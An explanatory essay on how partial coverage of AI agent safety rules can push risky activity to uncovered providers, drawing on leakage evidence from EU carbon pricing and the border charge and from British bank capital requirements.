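# Partial coverage of AI agent safety rules and the leakage of risky activity

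## What partial coverage is and how leakage is measured

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment account. Suppose a country adopts a safety rule requiring a person to approve every payment an agent makes. A company there that finds the approvals slow can hire an agent from a provider abroad, where no such rule exists. If that agent misreads an invoice or pays a scammer, no one reviews the payment in time to stop it. The rule makes some agents safer, but it also shifts some work to agents it doesn't cover.

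Partial coverage means that a rule binds some jurisdictions or firms and not others. It can lead to what economists call leakage, a rise in the regulated activity among those outside the rule that the rule itself causes. Whether such a rule is worth having depends on how much activity moves and how much damage it does after moving. Rules for AI agents are so new that much of the evidence has to come from other fields, where governments have dealt with the same problem for decades.

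### Constrained agents, covered and uncovered actors

A constrained agent must work under safety limits, such as human approval, restricted permissions, monitoring or refusal of dangerous tasks. These limits are separate from the agent's capability, so the same underlying model can run in both constrained and unconstrained agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework that sorts agents into five levels, treats an agent's autonomy as "a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability".

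OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is an everyday example. *权限* ("Permissions"), a page of OpenAI's product documentation, recommends an approval mode as the starting point for most tasks. In that mode, the agent can edit files in its current workspace and run routine commands, but it asks before it uses the internet or reaches outside the workspace. A user who wants fewer interruptions can switch on a full-access mode in the settings. This matters for leakage because a customer who wants to escape a constraint can go to a provider that has set up the same technology differently.

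Covered actors are the firms and users that a rule binds in practice. All others are uncovered, including those the rule binds only on paper, such as a small provider that no one inspects. Who is covered depends on what the rule attaches to. In the payments example, a rule for providers established in the country does not stop the foreign agent from serving customers there. A rule for anyone who uses an agent in the country would cover the company that hired it, provided a regulator could find out that the company was using it.

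### Which rules cover agents today

China has gone furthest in writing a policy specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026 its internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), state planning commission and industry ministry jointly published the Implementation Opinions on the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents. The Opinions define agents, in the wording of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". An official said in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that the agencies issued the Opinions because agents have high autonomy and extensive permissions, which bring privacy leaks, unauthorized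 actions and loss of control over their behaviour.

Two provisions come close to the payments example. Item 6 of the Opinions (in the full translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*) sorts decisions into three tiers: those only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorization, and those an agent may take by itself. Users keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it. The text does not assign specific decisions to the tiers. Geopolitechs lists some open questions, including whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or approve loans.

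Item 11 then divides agents by the sector they are used in. For sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and to apply filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An office agent that pays invoices could fall into either group, depending on whether officials treat it as office software or as a financial tool.

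Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether any of this binds companies. Reed Smith's *Hong Kong's new guidance on protecting personal data privacy* contrasts Hong Kong's non-binding guidance with a mainland framework it describes as more prescriptive and enforced by multiple agencies. Legal 500's practitioner guide, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, calls the Opinions a policy document and says China has no dedicated regulatory rules for agents yet.

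The official text supports Legal 500. It has no start date and no fines, although its opening section, which Sinocism printed alongside the Chinese original, uses legal-sounding language in making safety, reliability and trustworthiness "bottom-line requirements". Most of its items tell officials to research policies, develop standards, explore registration platforms and encourage industry associations. Even the filing, testing and recalls in item 11 are to proceed "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a company's duty to file has to come from some other law or rule.

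The document's form supports the same conclusion. Chinese documents titled "opinions" are normally regulatory documents, which should not have the force of law (Library of Congress, 2014). Under the Chinese rules on official paperwork, reproduced in CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, the form for publishing administrative regulations and rules is the "order", and the Opinions are not an order.

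Reed Smith's description fits Chinese AI law as a whole better than it fits the Opinions. Older binding measures already cover agents that generate content or make personalized recommendations, and Legal 500 reports that the Cyberspace Administration opened a national enforcement campaign in April 2026 whose targets included failures to file. A Chinese company would also be unwise to ignore a policy signed by three powerful agencies. So the Opinions probably shape behaviour by indicating what regulators will want, but a firm doesn't break the law merely by departing from them.

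By contrast, China's interim measures on humanlike AI services are binding. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover products that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Ten days earlier, *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were disabling their customized humanlike agents. The measures exclude tools without sustained emotional interaction, such as customer service bots, so they do not cover an agent that pays bills.

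Coverage is also partial among Chinese firms. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that 20 organizations launched a self-regulatory convention on agents on 4 November 2026. A research institute under the industry ministry led the group, which included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. The convention is voluntary and commits only the organizations that join. The Opinions had encouraged this kind of pact. Four of the convention's eight measures concern trust, security, internal governance and user protection, and the other four concern connecting agents to one another and spreading their use.

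The European Union has no separate regime for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include them. Agents that interact with people have had to meet transparency rules since 2 August 2026. If an agent's use makes it high-risk, further requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028. The underlying model may also be subject to obligations. Its autonomy and access to tools can count towards a finding that it poses systemic risk, which brings risk-management obligations. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

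California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates companies that train the largest AI models. It requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with the heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law is meant to prevent some agent risks, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it places no duties on a small company that builds a payments agent on another firm's model.

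Elsewhere, governments have mostly extended existing laws and frameworks. Ashurst's *Free agent?* describes March 2026 guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that applies existing consumer law to businesses that use agents, with fines of up to 10% of global turnover. In May 2026, Singapore published an updated governance framework that Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) calls a playbook for agentic AI.

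None of these instruments flatly requires a person to approve an agent's payments, but they show that coverage can stop at a border, a size threshold for the developer, a list of high-risk uses, or the list of companies that signed.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the rise in the activity among uncovered actors divided by the fall among covered ones. Say that providers in the country with the approval rule handled 1,000 payment tasks a day before the rule and handle 600 after it, a fall of 400. Providers not covered by the rule now handle 100 more a day than before, so the leakage rate is 100 divided by 400, or 25%. Companies gave the other 300 tasks back to their staff or stopped doing them.

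A rate of zero means that no activity moved. A rate of 100% means that the total amount of activity is unchanged and only its location is different. The rate can exceed 100%, for instance if companies that switch to an agent without approvals find it so convenient that they give it more work than the old one had.

The leakage calculation should include only changes that the rule causes, and these are hard to isolate when a technology is growing fast. Suppose that in the year after the rule, covered providers go from 1,000 tasks to 1,500 and uncovered providers go from 500 to 1,050. A before-and-after comparison would show no fall in covered activity, and the rise of 550 tasks among uncovered providers would look like heavy leakage. But if covered providers would have reached 1,900 tasks without the rule and uncovered providers 950, then the rule cut covered activity by 400 tasks and raised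 uncovered activity by 100. The leakage rate is again 25%.

Researchers can't observe the 1,900 or the 950, so they have to estimate them, usually from similar firms or places that the rule did not cover. Leakage interferes with this method because displaced tasks go to places outside the rule. If uncovered providers serve as the comparison group, their growth includes the 100 tasks that moved, so the rule appears to have suppressed more activity than it did. A good study therefore needs a comparison group that is outside the rule and does not receive the tasks it displaces.

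### How activity moves

Relocation is the route that gets the most attention. The provider of the payments agent sets up a subsidiary in a country without the approval rule, moves its servers or contracts there, and keeps operating. Nussbaum (2023) expected a great deal of this. In *Offshore*, he compared AI regulation to the control of money laundering and described a hypothetical company that wants to produce election misinformation. Its holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, runs it on data from a country with weak privacy law in a data centre leased in Brazil, and sends the profits through Guernsey. He also pointed to merchant ships, which owners register in Panama or Liberia to escape stricter safety and labour rules. He argued that software should be even harder to hold in place than ships, which are large and easy to track.

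The argument establishes that relocation is possible but gives little basis for estimating how much to expect. Nussbaum offered no measurements, and offshore finance and flags of convenience are famous because so much activity moved. Industries that stayed where they were are equally important evidence. He noted that the most effective AI systems of the time belonged to large firms with a lot to lose from irresponsible behaviour, and he based his prediction on the expectation that models would get smaller and spread.

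Activity can also move when customers switch providers, even if no firm relocates. The company in the payments example does this when it closes one account and opens another. For agents, switching is probably quicker than relocation, since a customer can change provider in an afternoon if the new agent connects to the same bank and email, while a firm that relocates needs lawyers, leases and staff. A study that covers only the first months after a rule would then capture most of the switching but little of the relocation.

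Leakage can also happen through prices. Suppose approvals make covered agents less useful, so covered providers run fewer of them and buy less computing power. If those providers make up a large part of the market, the price of computing power falls a little. Providers elsewhere, who may never have heard of the rule, then run more tasks because computing power costs them less. The rule has increased activity outside its coverage, although no provider has relocated and no customer has switched. The size of this effect depends on how much of the market's computing power covered providers buy and how easily suppliers can cut production.

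Leakage can also be negative, which means that the rule reduces the activity or its harm among uncovered actors. A provider that has built approval screens and logs for the covered market may find it cheaper to ship one product everywhere than to maintain two. Others may copy the design once someone has paid to develop it. A default like the approval mode in Codex would be easy to carry across borders. But an agent's constraints are also easy to vary by market, and item 38 of the Chinese Opinions supports "localization", the adaptation of agents to the laws and customs of each country where Chinese firms sell them. A developer that adapts its agents this way exports the strict version only to countries with strict rules. Where safer methods do spread, a rate calculated from task counts will miss much of the benefit, because the uncovered agents may do as many tasks as before but more safely.

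### Circumvention and regulatory competition

A company can get around the approval rule without leaving its covered provider. It might log in through a foreign address so that the provider takes it for a customer abroad, or make the agent's payments look like an employee's. This is circumvention, which means continuing to use a covered service while hiding the fact that the rule applies. It can look just like leakage in the data, because the task drops out of the domestic count and reappears in the foreign one. Better identity checks may stop a customer who lies about their location, but they do nothing about one who has openly moved to another provider. Preventing that requires extending the rule to the other provider.

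Regulatory competition is a change in the rules themselves. A neighbouring government sees that providers dislike the approval rule and promises never to adopt one, or the first government, worried about losing its providers, weakens its own rule. Nussbaum pointed to American states that compete for business in this way, such as Delaware for company registrations and South Dakota for trusts. Leakage can happen without any government changing its rules, and governments can start to compete because they fear leakage that never happens. Nussbaum's picture of offshore AI combines hidden ownership, relocation and governments bidding for business, which makes it vivid but hard to test. A leakage rate describes how firms and customers respond to a given set of rules, so it has to be estimated again if the rules change.

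### When leakage cancels the benefit

A leakage rate counts the tasks that moved without measuring how harmful they are. The 100 that moved in the example could be subscriptions for office coffee or transfers of a company's savings. The rule's main purpose is to reduce the danger of the 600 tasks that stayed, and the rate doesn't measure that either.

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how leakage affects total harm. It starts with the simplest case, in which every task either stays under the rule or moves to uncovered agents. Before the rule, there are N tasks, each causing harm h, so total harm is N × h. The rule cuts the harm of each task that stays by a share s. A share m of the tasks moves, and each of those causes k times the harm it caused before the rule.

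The tasks that stay number (1 − m) × N and cause harm of (1 − s) × h each. Those that move number m × N and cause k × h each. Total harm after the rule is therefore

N × h × [(1 − m)(1 − s) + mk].

This is lower than N × h when the expression in square brackets is below 1. Multiplying it out gives

1 − s − m + ms + mk < 1,

and after subtracting 1 from both sides and collecting the terms with m,

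m × (s + k − 1) < s.

Dividing by the bracket gives the limit:

m < s / (s + k − 1).

The last step requires s + k − 1 to be positive, which is true whenever a task does more harm outside the rule than under it. The limit, called the break-even share, is the share of activity that can move outside the rule before the rule stops reducing total harm.

Suppose a rule removes 80% of the harm from each task that stays, and tasks that move become three times as harmful. If every task was equally harmful before, the rule reduces total harm only when fewer than 0.8 / 2.8, or about 29%, of tasks move. For example, suppose there are 1,000 tasks that each caused one unit of harm before the rule. If 200 move, the 800 that stay cause 160 units and the 200 that moved cause 600, for a total of 760. If 300 move, the total is 140 plus 900, or 1,040, which is more than the original 1,000.

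| Harm of a moved task, compared with before the rule (k) | Limit if the rule removes 80% of harm per task | Limit if it removes 50% | Limit if it removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 62% | 50% | 29% |
| 2 times | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 times | 29% | 20% | 9% |
| 5 times | 17% | 11% | 5% |

The top row matters most. If a task is no more dangerous abroad than it was at home before the rule, even a weak rule leaves a gain unless the movement is total. It is natural to start by assuming the danger is no greater, since the foreign agent now makes payments without approval, just as the company's agent did before the rule. Anyone who argues that a partial rule will backfire has to explain why the move itself adds danger.

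The value of k can exceed 1 because the foreign provider may be less competent, or may keep no records, so that the home police cannot trace a theft. The old provider may also have voluntarily run fraud checks that the foreign one doesn't. But k could fall below 1 if the agents outside the rule are less capable and customers trust them with less. Its value varies by activity and can only be determined from evidence about the particular activity.

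The limit in the table is not a limit on the leakage rate, though both are percentages and people could easily confuse them. The break-even share is a share of all the tasks that existed before the rule. The leakage rate is a share of the fall among covered actors. In the earlier example the leakage rate was 25%, but the 100 tasks that moved were only 10% of the original 1,000, and another 300 ceased to be agent tasks. With s at 0.8 and k at 3, the 600 tasks that stayed cause 120 units of harm and the 100 that moved cause 300, so harm falls from 1,000 to 420. With the same fall of 400, the leakage rate would have to reach about 73% before the gain disappeared. (The 300 abandoned tasks presumably did somebody some good. The calculation ignores that loss, as it ignores the cost of the approvals.)

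It also assumes that all tasks are equally harmful to begin with, which is the assumption most likely to mislead. The customers with the strongest reason to avoid an approval rule may be those whose payments would be rejected on review. Suppose that 10% of the tasks account for half of all the harm, that exactly those tasks move, and that none of the others disappear. With k at 3, the tasks that moved cause 1,500 units of harm and those that stayed cause 100, a total of 1,600 against 1,000 before. Harm has risen by 60%, even though the share of tasks that moved is well below the limit of 29%. The formula still works if m stands for the share of the original harm that moves, which here is 50%, but calculating that share requires knowing which tasks moved as well as how many.

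## Carbon pricing: what forecasts predicted and what studies later found

Climate policy has produced more research on leakage than any other field, and most of it concerns a handful of carbon markets. The most studied is the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. The EU caps the total emissions of the power stations, factories and other polluters in the system and issues permits up to that cap. A company must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that find cuts expensive, and this trade puts a price on carbon. The cap shrinks at a yearly rate of 4.3% until 2027 and 4.4% from 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

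The EU Emissions Trading System suits leakage research because it is old, large and confined to one part of the world. *The impact of the EU Emissions Trading System on competitiveness* (Verde, 2018) reports that the system has priced about half of the EU's emissions, and describes fears about competitiveness and leakage as the main obstacles to any country pricing carbon alone.

Carbon is also easier to reason about than the payments in the earlier example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. A leakage rate measured in tonnes is therefore the share of the climate benefit that is lost. If European companies cut 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 27 as a result, global emissions still fall by 73 tonnes, and the policy keeps helping as long as leakage stays below 100%.

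### How a carbon price moves emissions

Suppose a German steel mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. Permits traded at about €79 a tonne in July 2026, according to S&P Global, so if the mill had to buy permits for all its emissions, its steel would cost €158 a tonne more to make. A mill outside the EU has no such cost and can undercut it. The German mill loses customers, the foreign mill produces more, and emissions rise abroad.

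The German company might instead keep its mill running and build the next one in a country without a carbon price. This kind of leakage lasts, because a new mill can run for decades.

Emissions can rise abroad even if no European company loses a sale. When European industry burns less coal and gas, world prices for those fuels fall, and factories and households elsewhere burn more of them.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of research on carbon markets around the world, describes how leakage can also occur within the regulated country. When a carbon market exempts small companies, production can shift to them, and in some of the models reviewed, these companies pollute more. Laws that regulate only the largest AI developers could similarly shift risky activity to smaller ones.

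### What the models predicted

Most forecasts come from economic models that researchers run twice, once with a carbon price and once without it to estimate what would happen otherwise. The predicted leakage rate therefore depends on the models' assumptions, such as how readily a carmaker replaces German steel with Turkish steel when the German price rises.

Chen and colleagues searched two research databases in May 2024 and kept 64 studies, excluding after-the-fact studies with a medium or high risk of bias. Twenty-five modelling studies gave leakage rates that could be compared, ranging from −8% to 90% with a mean of 27%. Chen and colleagues describe the mean as illustrative and warn against applying it to other schemes. An earlier review, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014), found a typical range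 of 5% to 25% and a mean of 14% for policies with no charge on imports.

Chen and colleagues then used a regression to find which features of a modelled policy are associated with more or less leakage. When a scheme covers 10 percentage points more of the world's emissions, leakage is about 4.7 points lower. An anti-leakage measure, such as a charge on imports or a subsidy tied to output, is associated with a drop of about 9 points, roughly the same as expanding coverage from a tenth of world emissions to three tenths. Surprisingly, a higher carbon price is not associated with more leakage in these models, though in many of them the price results from the other assumptions.

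Which countries join can matter more than how many. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort. China is a large market and makes many of the energy-intensive goods that would otherwise replace European ones. The 3% excludes the effect of cheaper fuel. According to another model in the review, the coalition has to include fuel-exporting countries to limit that effect.

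All of these results come from models. Each of the 217 observations in the regression is a simulation output, and none measures the effect of a real country joining or leaving a coalition. The regression shows how forecasts change when modellers assume a larger coalition. If the models share a mistaken assumption, the regression results will reflect it.

The choice of model also has a large effect on the estimated leakage rate. In the same regression, models of the whole economy give rates about 17 points lower than narrower models do, nearly twice the drop associated with anti-leakage measures. Two earlier reviews, including Branger and Quirion's, found the opposite, with higher rates in whole-economy models. The finding that larger coalitions leak less still deserves some confidence, because it has a clear explanation and several reviews agree on it. But the 4.7-point figure is a weak basis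 for predicting what a real coalition would achieve.

### What studies found afterwards

Studies of what happened mostly found less leakage than forecast. Verde (2020), updating his earlier survey, reviewed the statistical studies of the European system and found no evidence of significant leakage and no widespread effects, good or bad, on the competitiveness of the companies in it. He added that most of the evidence came from the first two trading periods, which ended in 2012, and that researchers had barely looked at long-term investment.

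Chen and colleagues pooled the later evidence by the route that emissions might take:

| Route | Evidence pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 13 estimates from 3 studies | No significant effect |
| Electricity trade between US states | 60 estimates from 4 studies | A small, significant rise in coal power outside the schemes, and a larger but very uncertain rise in other power |
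| Transfers of emissions within a company | 4 studies | No significant effect overall |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | A significant shift towards places without a carbon price |

The investment result is the clearest sign of leakage in the table, but it isn't a leakage rate. The studies behind it measure things such as the number of new subsidiaries or the value of foreign investment. A company that opens a foreign subsidiary may be moving a furnace or a sales office, so these measures alone don't show how many tonnes of emissions moved abroad.

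More recent work supports the idea that investment responds to carbon prices. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, used detailed company data to estimate how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a company puts new capacity there. Companies that use a lot of energy, or can't easily switch to cleaner fuels, were more likely to invest outside the European system. However, Chen and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study found only a small amount of leakage overall.

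The broadest estimate of leakage through trade comes from an OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*. It covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and calculates a leakage rate for each sector in each country. The median rate is about 3%, but a minority of much higher rates raises the mean to 14%. Rates are higher in small, open economies. They are also higher in high-emission sectors such as basic metals, so the median probably understates the overall share of emissions that leaks.

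In a VoxEU column based on their 2023 working paper, Böning, Di Nino and Folger concluded that leakage from Europe was less negligible than earlier studies had suggested. They compared industries inside and outside the system, in and beyond the EU, before and after 2005. They found that the system cut the EU's emissions by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, while emissions from the same industries rose elsewhere. Their method allows for general trends in each industry, but heavy industry grew quickly in Asia in those years, largely for reasons unrelated to European permits, and any of that growth the statistical controls missed would look like leakage. Their result is a reason to doubt that leakage was zero, but it doesn't establish a rate.

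The American electricity studies offer firmer evidence that activity moved. Several northeastern states run a carbon market for power stations, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. After it began, utilities in those states bought more power from neighbouring states, mostly from efficient gas plants. This was leakage, because emissions rose outside the scheme. But gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal per unit of electricity, so total emissions could still fall where imported gas power replaced local coal power. In the earlier formula, k was below 1 because the activity did less harm after it moved.

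### Why the forecasts and the measurements differ

The forecasts and later studies differ partly because they measure different things. A model can add up leakage through every route, including cheaper fuel in other countries. A study of company records or trade flows usually measures one route at a time and can't detect a factory in India that burns more coal because Europe burns less. Total leakage could therefore be larger even if these studies find little leakage through trade.

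The early European system also gave companies little reason to abandon their factories. It issued more permits than companies needed, and prices were low for much of its first decade, as Kuin notes in a thesis at Delft University of Technology. Prices stayed low from 2012 to 2017, according to *Third Time's a Charm?*, a study of the system's third trading period. The price has since risen a lot, so the early studies provide little evidence of how companies will respond to €79.

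Free permits weakened the test further. The EU gives many companies in the system some of the permits they need, a practice called free allocation. The number of free permits depends on a benchmark based on the most efficient 10% of producers in each sector, according to EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions*. Under the Commission's proposed benchmarks, free permits would cover about 75% of industrial emissions.

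A mill that emits two million tonnes a year would then receive 1.5 million free permits and have to buy half a million. At €79 each, those would cost €39.5 million, compared with €158 million without free allocation. The mill still has a reason to cut emissions, because each tonne it avoids leaves it with one fewer permit to buy or one more to sell. But it stops receiving free permits if it closes and moves abroad, so free allocation is partly a payment for staying. The public pays for this through lost auction revenue. Steel prices may also reflect less of the carbon cost, which gives buyers less reason to use other materials.

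The early studies therefore found low leakage under a carbon price combined with generous compensation. They don't show how much leakage an uncompensated price would have caused, so a costly safety rule for AI agents that offered companies no compensation might not keep leakage as low.

Moving is also expensive, whereas permits were a small part of many companies' costs, and some companies could pass that expense on to customers. A cement maker that moved would have to pay to ship a heavy, cheap product back to its old market, and a chemical company may depend on skilled staff and nearby customers. Even a company that decides to leave will usually wait until its existing plant needs replacing, so a study that ends after seven years would miss many of these moves. In the studies of European companies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, investment leakage was stronger in industries that have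 less money tied up in equipment and can move more easily.

These explanations don't fully account for China's regional carbon markets. The average price there was only about $5 a tonne, yet studies found companies shifting investment out of the covered regions within about three years. Companies also moved emissions to sister companies that the markets didn't cover. One possible reason is that a company in a Chinese pilot region could escape the price by expanding in another province, under the same national laws and in the same language, whereas a German company that leaves the EU faces a much bigger change. The evidence on regional schemes is mixed, though, as the Japanese results below show.

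A utility can buy power from the next state without building anything, and models and later studies broadly agree that leakage happens in electricity. One model estimated leakage of 45% for California's carbon market. Another study estimated 42%, but said the figure could exceed 100% if it included extra American coal exports and gas production. The effects in Europe may therefore be small in large part because steel mills are hard to move. Customers who can switch AI agents in an afternoon are more like the utility than the steelmaker.

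### The case for negative leakage

The spread of cleaner technology is one possible source of negative leakage. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) described another, which requires no new technology.

Their model has two sectors and puts a higher carbon tax on one of them. The tax raises the price of that sector's product, so consumers buy more of the other product and the other sector's emissions rise, which is ordinary leakage. But the taxed sector also replaces carbon with clean inputs. For example, a power company needs more capital for turbines and other equipment to burn less coal. In an earlier version of the paper, Fullerton, Karney and Baylis say the taxed sector draws this capital away from the untaxed one, which then produces and emits less. If this effect is larger than the shift in what consumers buy, emissions fall in both sectors.

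Fullerton told the University of Illinois News Bureau that other researchers had overlooked this effect, and that fears about a country acting alone were therefore overstated. The effect requires limited capital that can move from the untaxed sector to the taxed one. If the taxed sector can get new capital without taking it from other users, or if capital can't move between the two sectors, this mechanism does not shrink the untaxed sector.

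In a follow-up, *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney looked only at the economic effects of the tax, leaving out the benefit of lower emissions. In their model, the tax made people worse off in every case of negative leakage, but could make them better off when there was ordinary leakage. Less leakage is therefore not always a sign of a better policy.

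The evidence that negative leakage happens in practice is thin. The lowest rate in the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues compared was about −8%. The best real-world example in their review comes from Japan, where companies subject to the carbon markets in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at their facilities elsewhere. The companies probably applied the same energy-saving methods at all their sites, which is a different process from the competition for capital in the model. The review included no after-the-fact studies of cleaner technology spreading to other countries, partly because the process can take a long time. The OECD working paper offers some indirect support. Policies that subsidize clean technology or set standards tended to lower the carbon content of imports, while carbon taxes and trading systems tended to raise it.

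### From free permits to a border charge

The EU is now replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, and has applied in full since 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making their goods, at a price that follows that of EU permits. A foreign mill that emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel would lose its advantage over a German mill with the same emissions.

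The charge on importers grows as the EU phases out free permits. While European mills still receive most of their permits free, charging importers for every tonne would put foreign mills at a disadvantage, so the EU reduces the importer's bill to match. Free permits for these sectors fall by only 2.5% a year in 2026 and 2027, according to *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead* from the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum for governments with carbon markets. Importers can also deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, and the detailed rules name Turkey's trading system as one that counts, according to Haas (2026), *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. This gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the revenue, an idea related to proposals for climate clubs.

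The EU can't inspect every foreign factory, so importers who lack verified figures must use default estimates of their suppliers' emissions. For most goods, the EU adds 10% to these estimates in 2026, rising to 30% from 2028. Suppliers with clean production therefore benefit from having their emissions verified. Businesses that import less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year are exempt.

Certificate sales don't begin until 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September 2027 to pay the border charge for 2026. Estimates of how well the charge prevents leakage therefore still come from models. With everything else held constant, a border charge lowered leakage by about 6 percentage points in Branger and Quirion's review and by about 8 in Chen and colleagues' regression. Neither result suggests that it would stop leakage altogether. The charge does nothing about cheaper fuel abroad,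 and because it applies only to imports, it doesn't help European companies competing for customers outside the EU.

A company can also avoid the charge on steel by turning the steel into a simple finished product before importing it. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from 2028. Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally. *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026) describes an emergency brake in the deal, which can suspend the charge for up to a year in every ten if prices rise 62% above their five-year average for six months.

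Foreign producers can also send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the dirtier ones elsewhere, a practice called resource shuffling. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that Chinese exporters would face charges of €1,385 million a year by 2034 if their goods had average Chinese emissions, but €303 million if they reserved their lowest-carbon products for Europe. The steel they send to Europe is only 0.8% of China's flat steel output, so a few clean plants could supply nearly all of it. If those plants would have run anyway, the lower charges would not reflect any cut in emissions.

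Fear of leakage is slowing the replacement of free permits. In July 2026 the Commission proposed restoring 15% of the free permits withdrawn because of the border charge, starting in 2028, and delaying the end of free allocation in the sectors the charge covers to 2038, according to ICAP. The proposal isn't law yet. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports that a compromise text leaked in November also contains concessions on free permits. Free permits don't raise total emissions by themselves, because they come out of the same cap. But the Commission's package would also let the cap fall more slowly, by 3.7% a year from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% a year from 2036 to 2040. That would allow more emissions inside the EU whether or not any factory left.

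## Bank capital rules: lending that moved to lenders outside the rule

Steel mills are hard to move, but a business that finds its bank too expensive can often borrow from another lender in the same city, and the same rule may not cover that lender. Banking therefore shows how much activity can leak when customers don't have to relocate.

### Why a capital requirement makes lending dearer

Most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors and other creditors. The rest, which regulators call capital, comes from its shareholders. Shareholders bear the first losses when borrowers default, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans before its depositors' money is at risk. A capital requirement sets a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Under an 8% requirement, a bank needs £8 of capital for every £100 of ordinary business loans.

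Capital usually costs a bank more than borrowed money. Debt has tax advantages, and share prices tend to fall when a bank announces a sale of new shares, because investors suspect it is hiding bad news. A bank facing a higher capital requirement can raise more capital or lend less. Suppose a bank has £10.8 million of capital, just enough for £100 million of loans at a requirement of 10.8%. If the regulator raises the requirement to 11.8% and the bank raises no new capital, it can support only about £91.5 million of loans.

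Some economists doubt that capital is much more expensive than debt. If they are right, banks could meet a higher capital requirement by selling shares and keep lending about as much as before, so borrowers would have little reason to move to lenders outside the rule.

### British banks and foreign branches

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) measures leakage using something close to an experiment in British bank regulation between 1998 and 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised. The requirements ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%.

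The study included 104 banks under these requirements, of which 48 were British-owned and 56 were British subsidiaries of foreign banks. It also included 173 branches of foreign banks. A branch is legally part of its parent, so the parent's home regulator set its requirement, which was typically only 8%.

Aiyar and colleagues argue that the FSA usually raised a bank's requirement for reasons other than bad loans, which might have led the bank to cut its lending anyway. FSA reviews concentrated on a bank's organization, systems and reporting, and changes in the amount of bad debt a bank wrote off did not predict changes in its requirement. The researchers also allowed for differences in demand, using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to. They acknowledge that these checks are not conclusive.

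They found that raising a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point reduced its lending growth by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. Banks adjusted mainly by lending less, and they found no significant link between higher requirements and the amount of capital banks held. The figures cover lending to non-financial businesses and exclude mortgages.

To measure leakage, the researchers compared each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When a higher requirement reduced the regulated banks' lending by 1%, the branch's lending rose by about 3%. But the average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion a quarter, against £630 million for the average branch. Allowing for the difference in size and for the larger number of branches gives the leakage rate:

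3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33.

Foreign branches added about £33 million in lending for every £100 million that regulated banks cut. The study's six estimates of this share, which use different statistical controls, range from 30% to 36%, and each is also subject to sampling error.

Customers could also have moved from one regulated bank to another, which would have made the rule's effect on total lending look larger than it was. Aiyar and colleagues tested for this and found no significant shift. They suggest that foreign branches were better placed to attract these customers because their capital requirements were lower.

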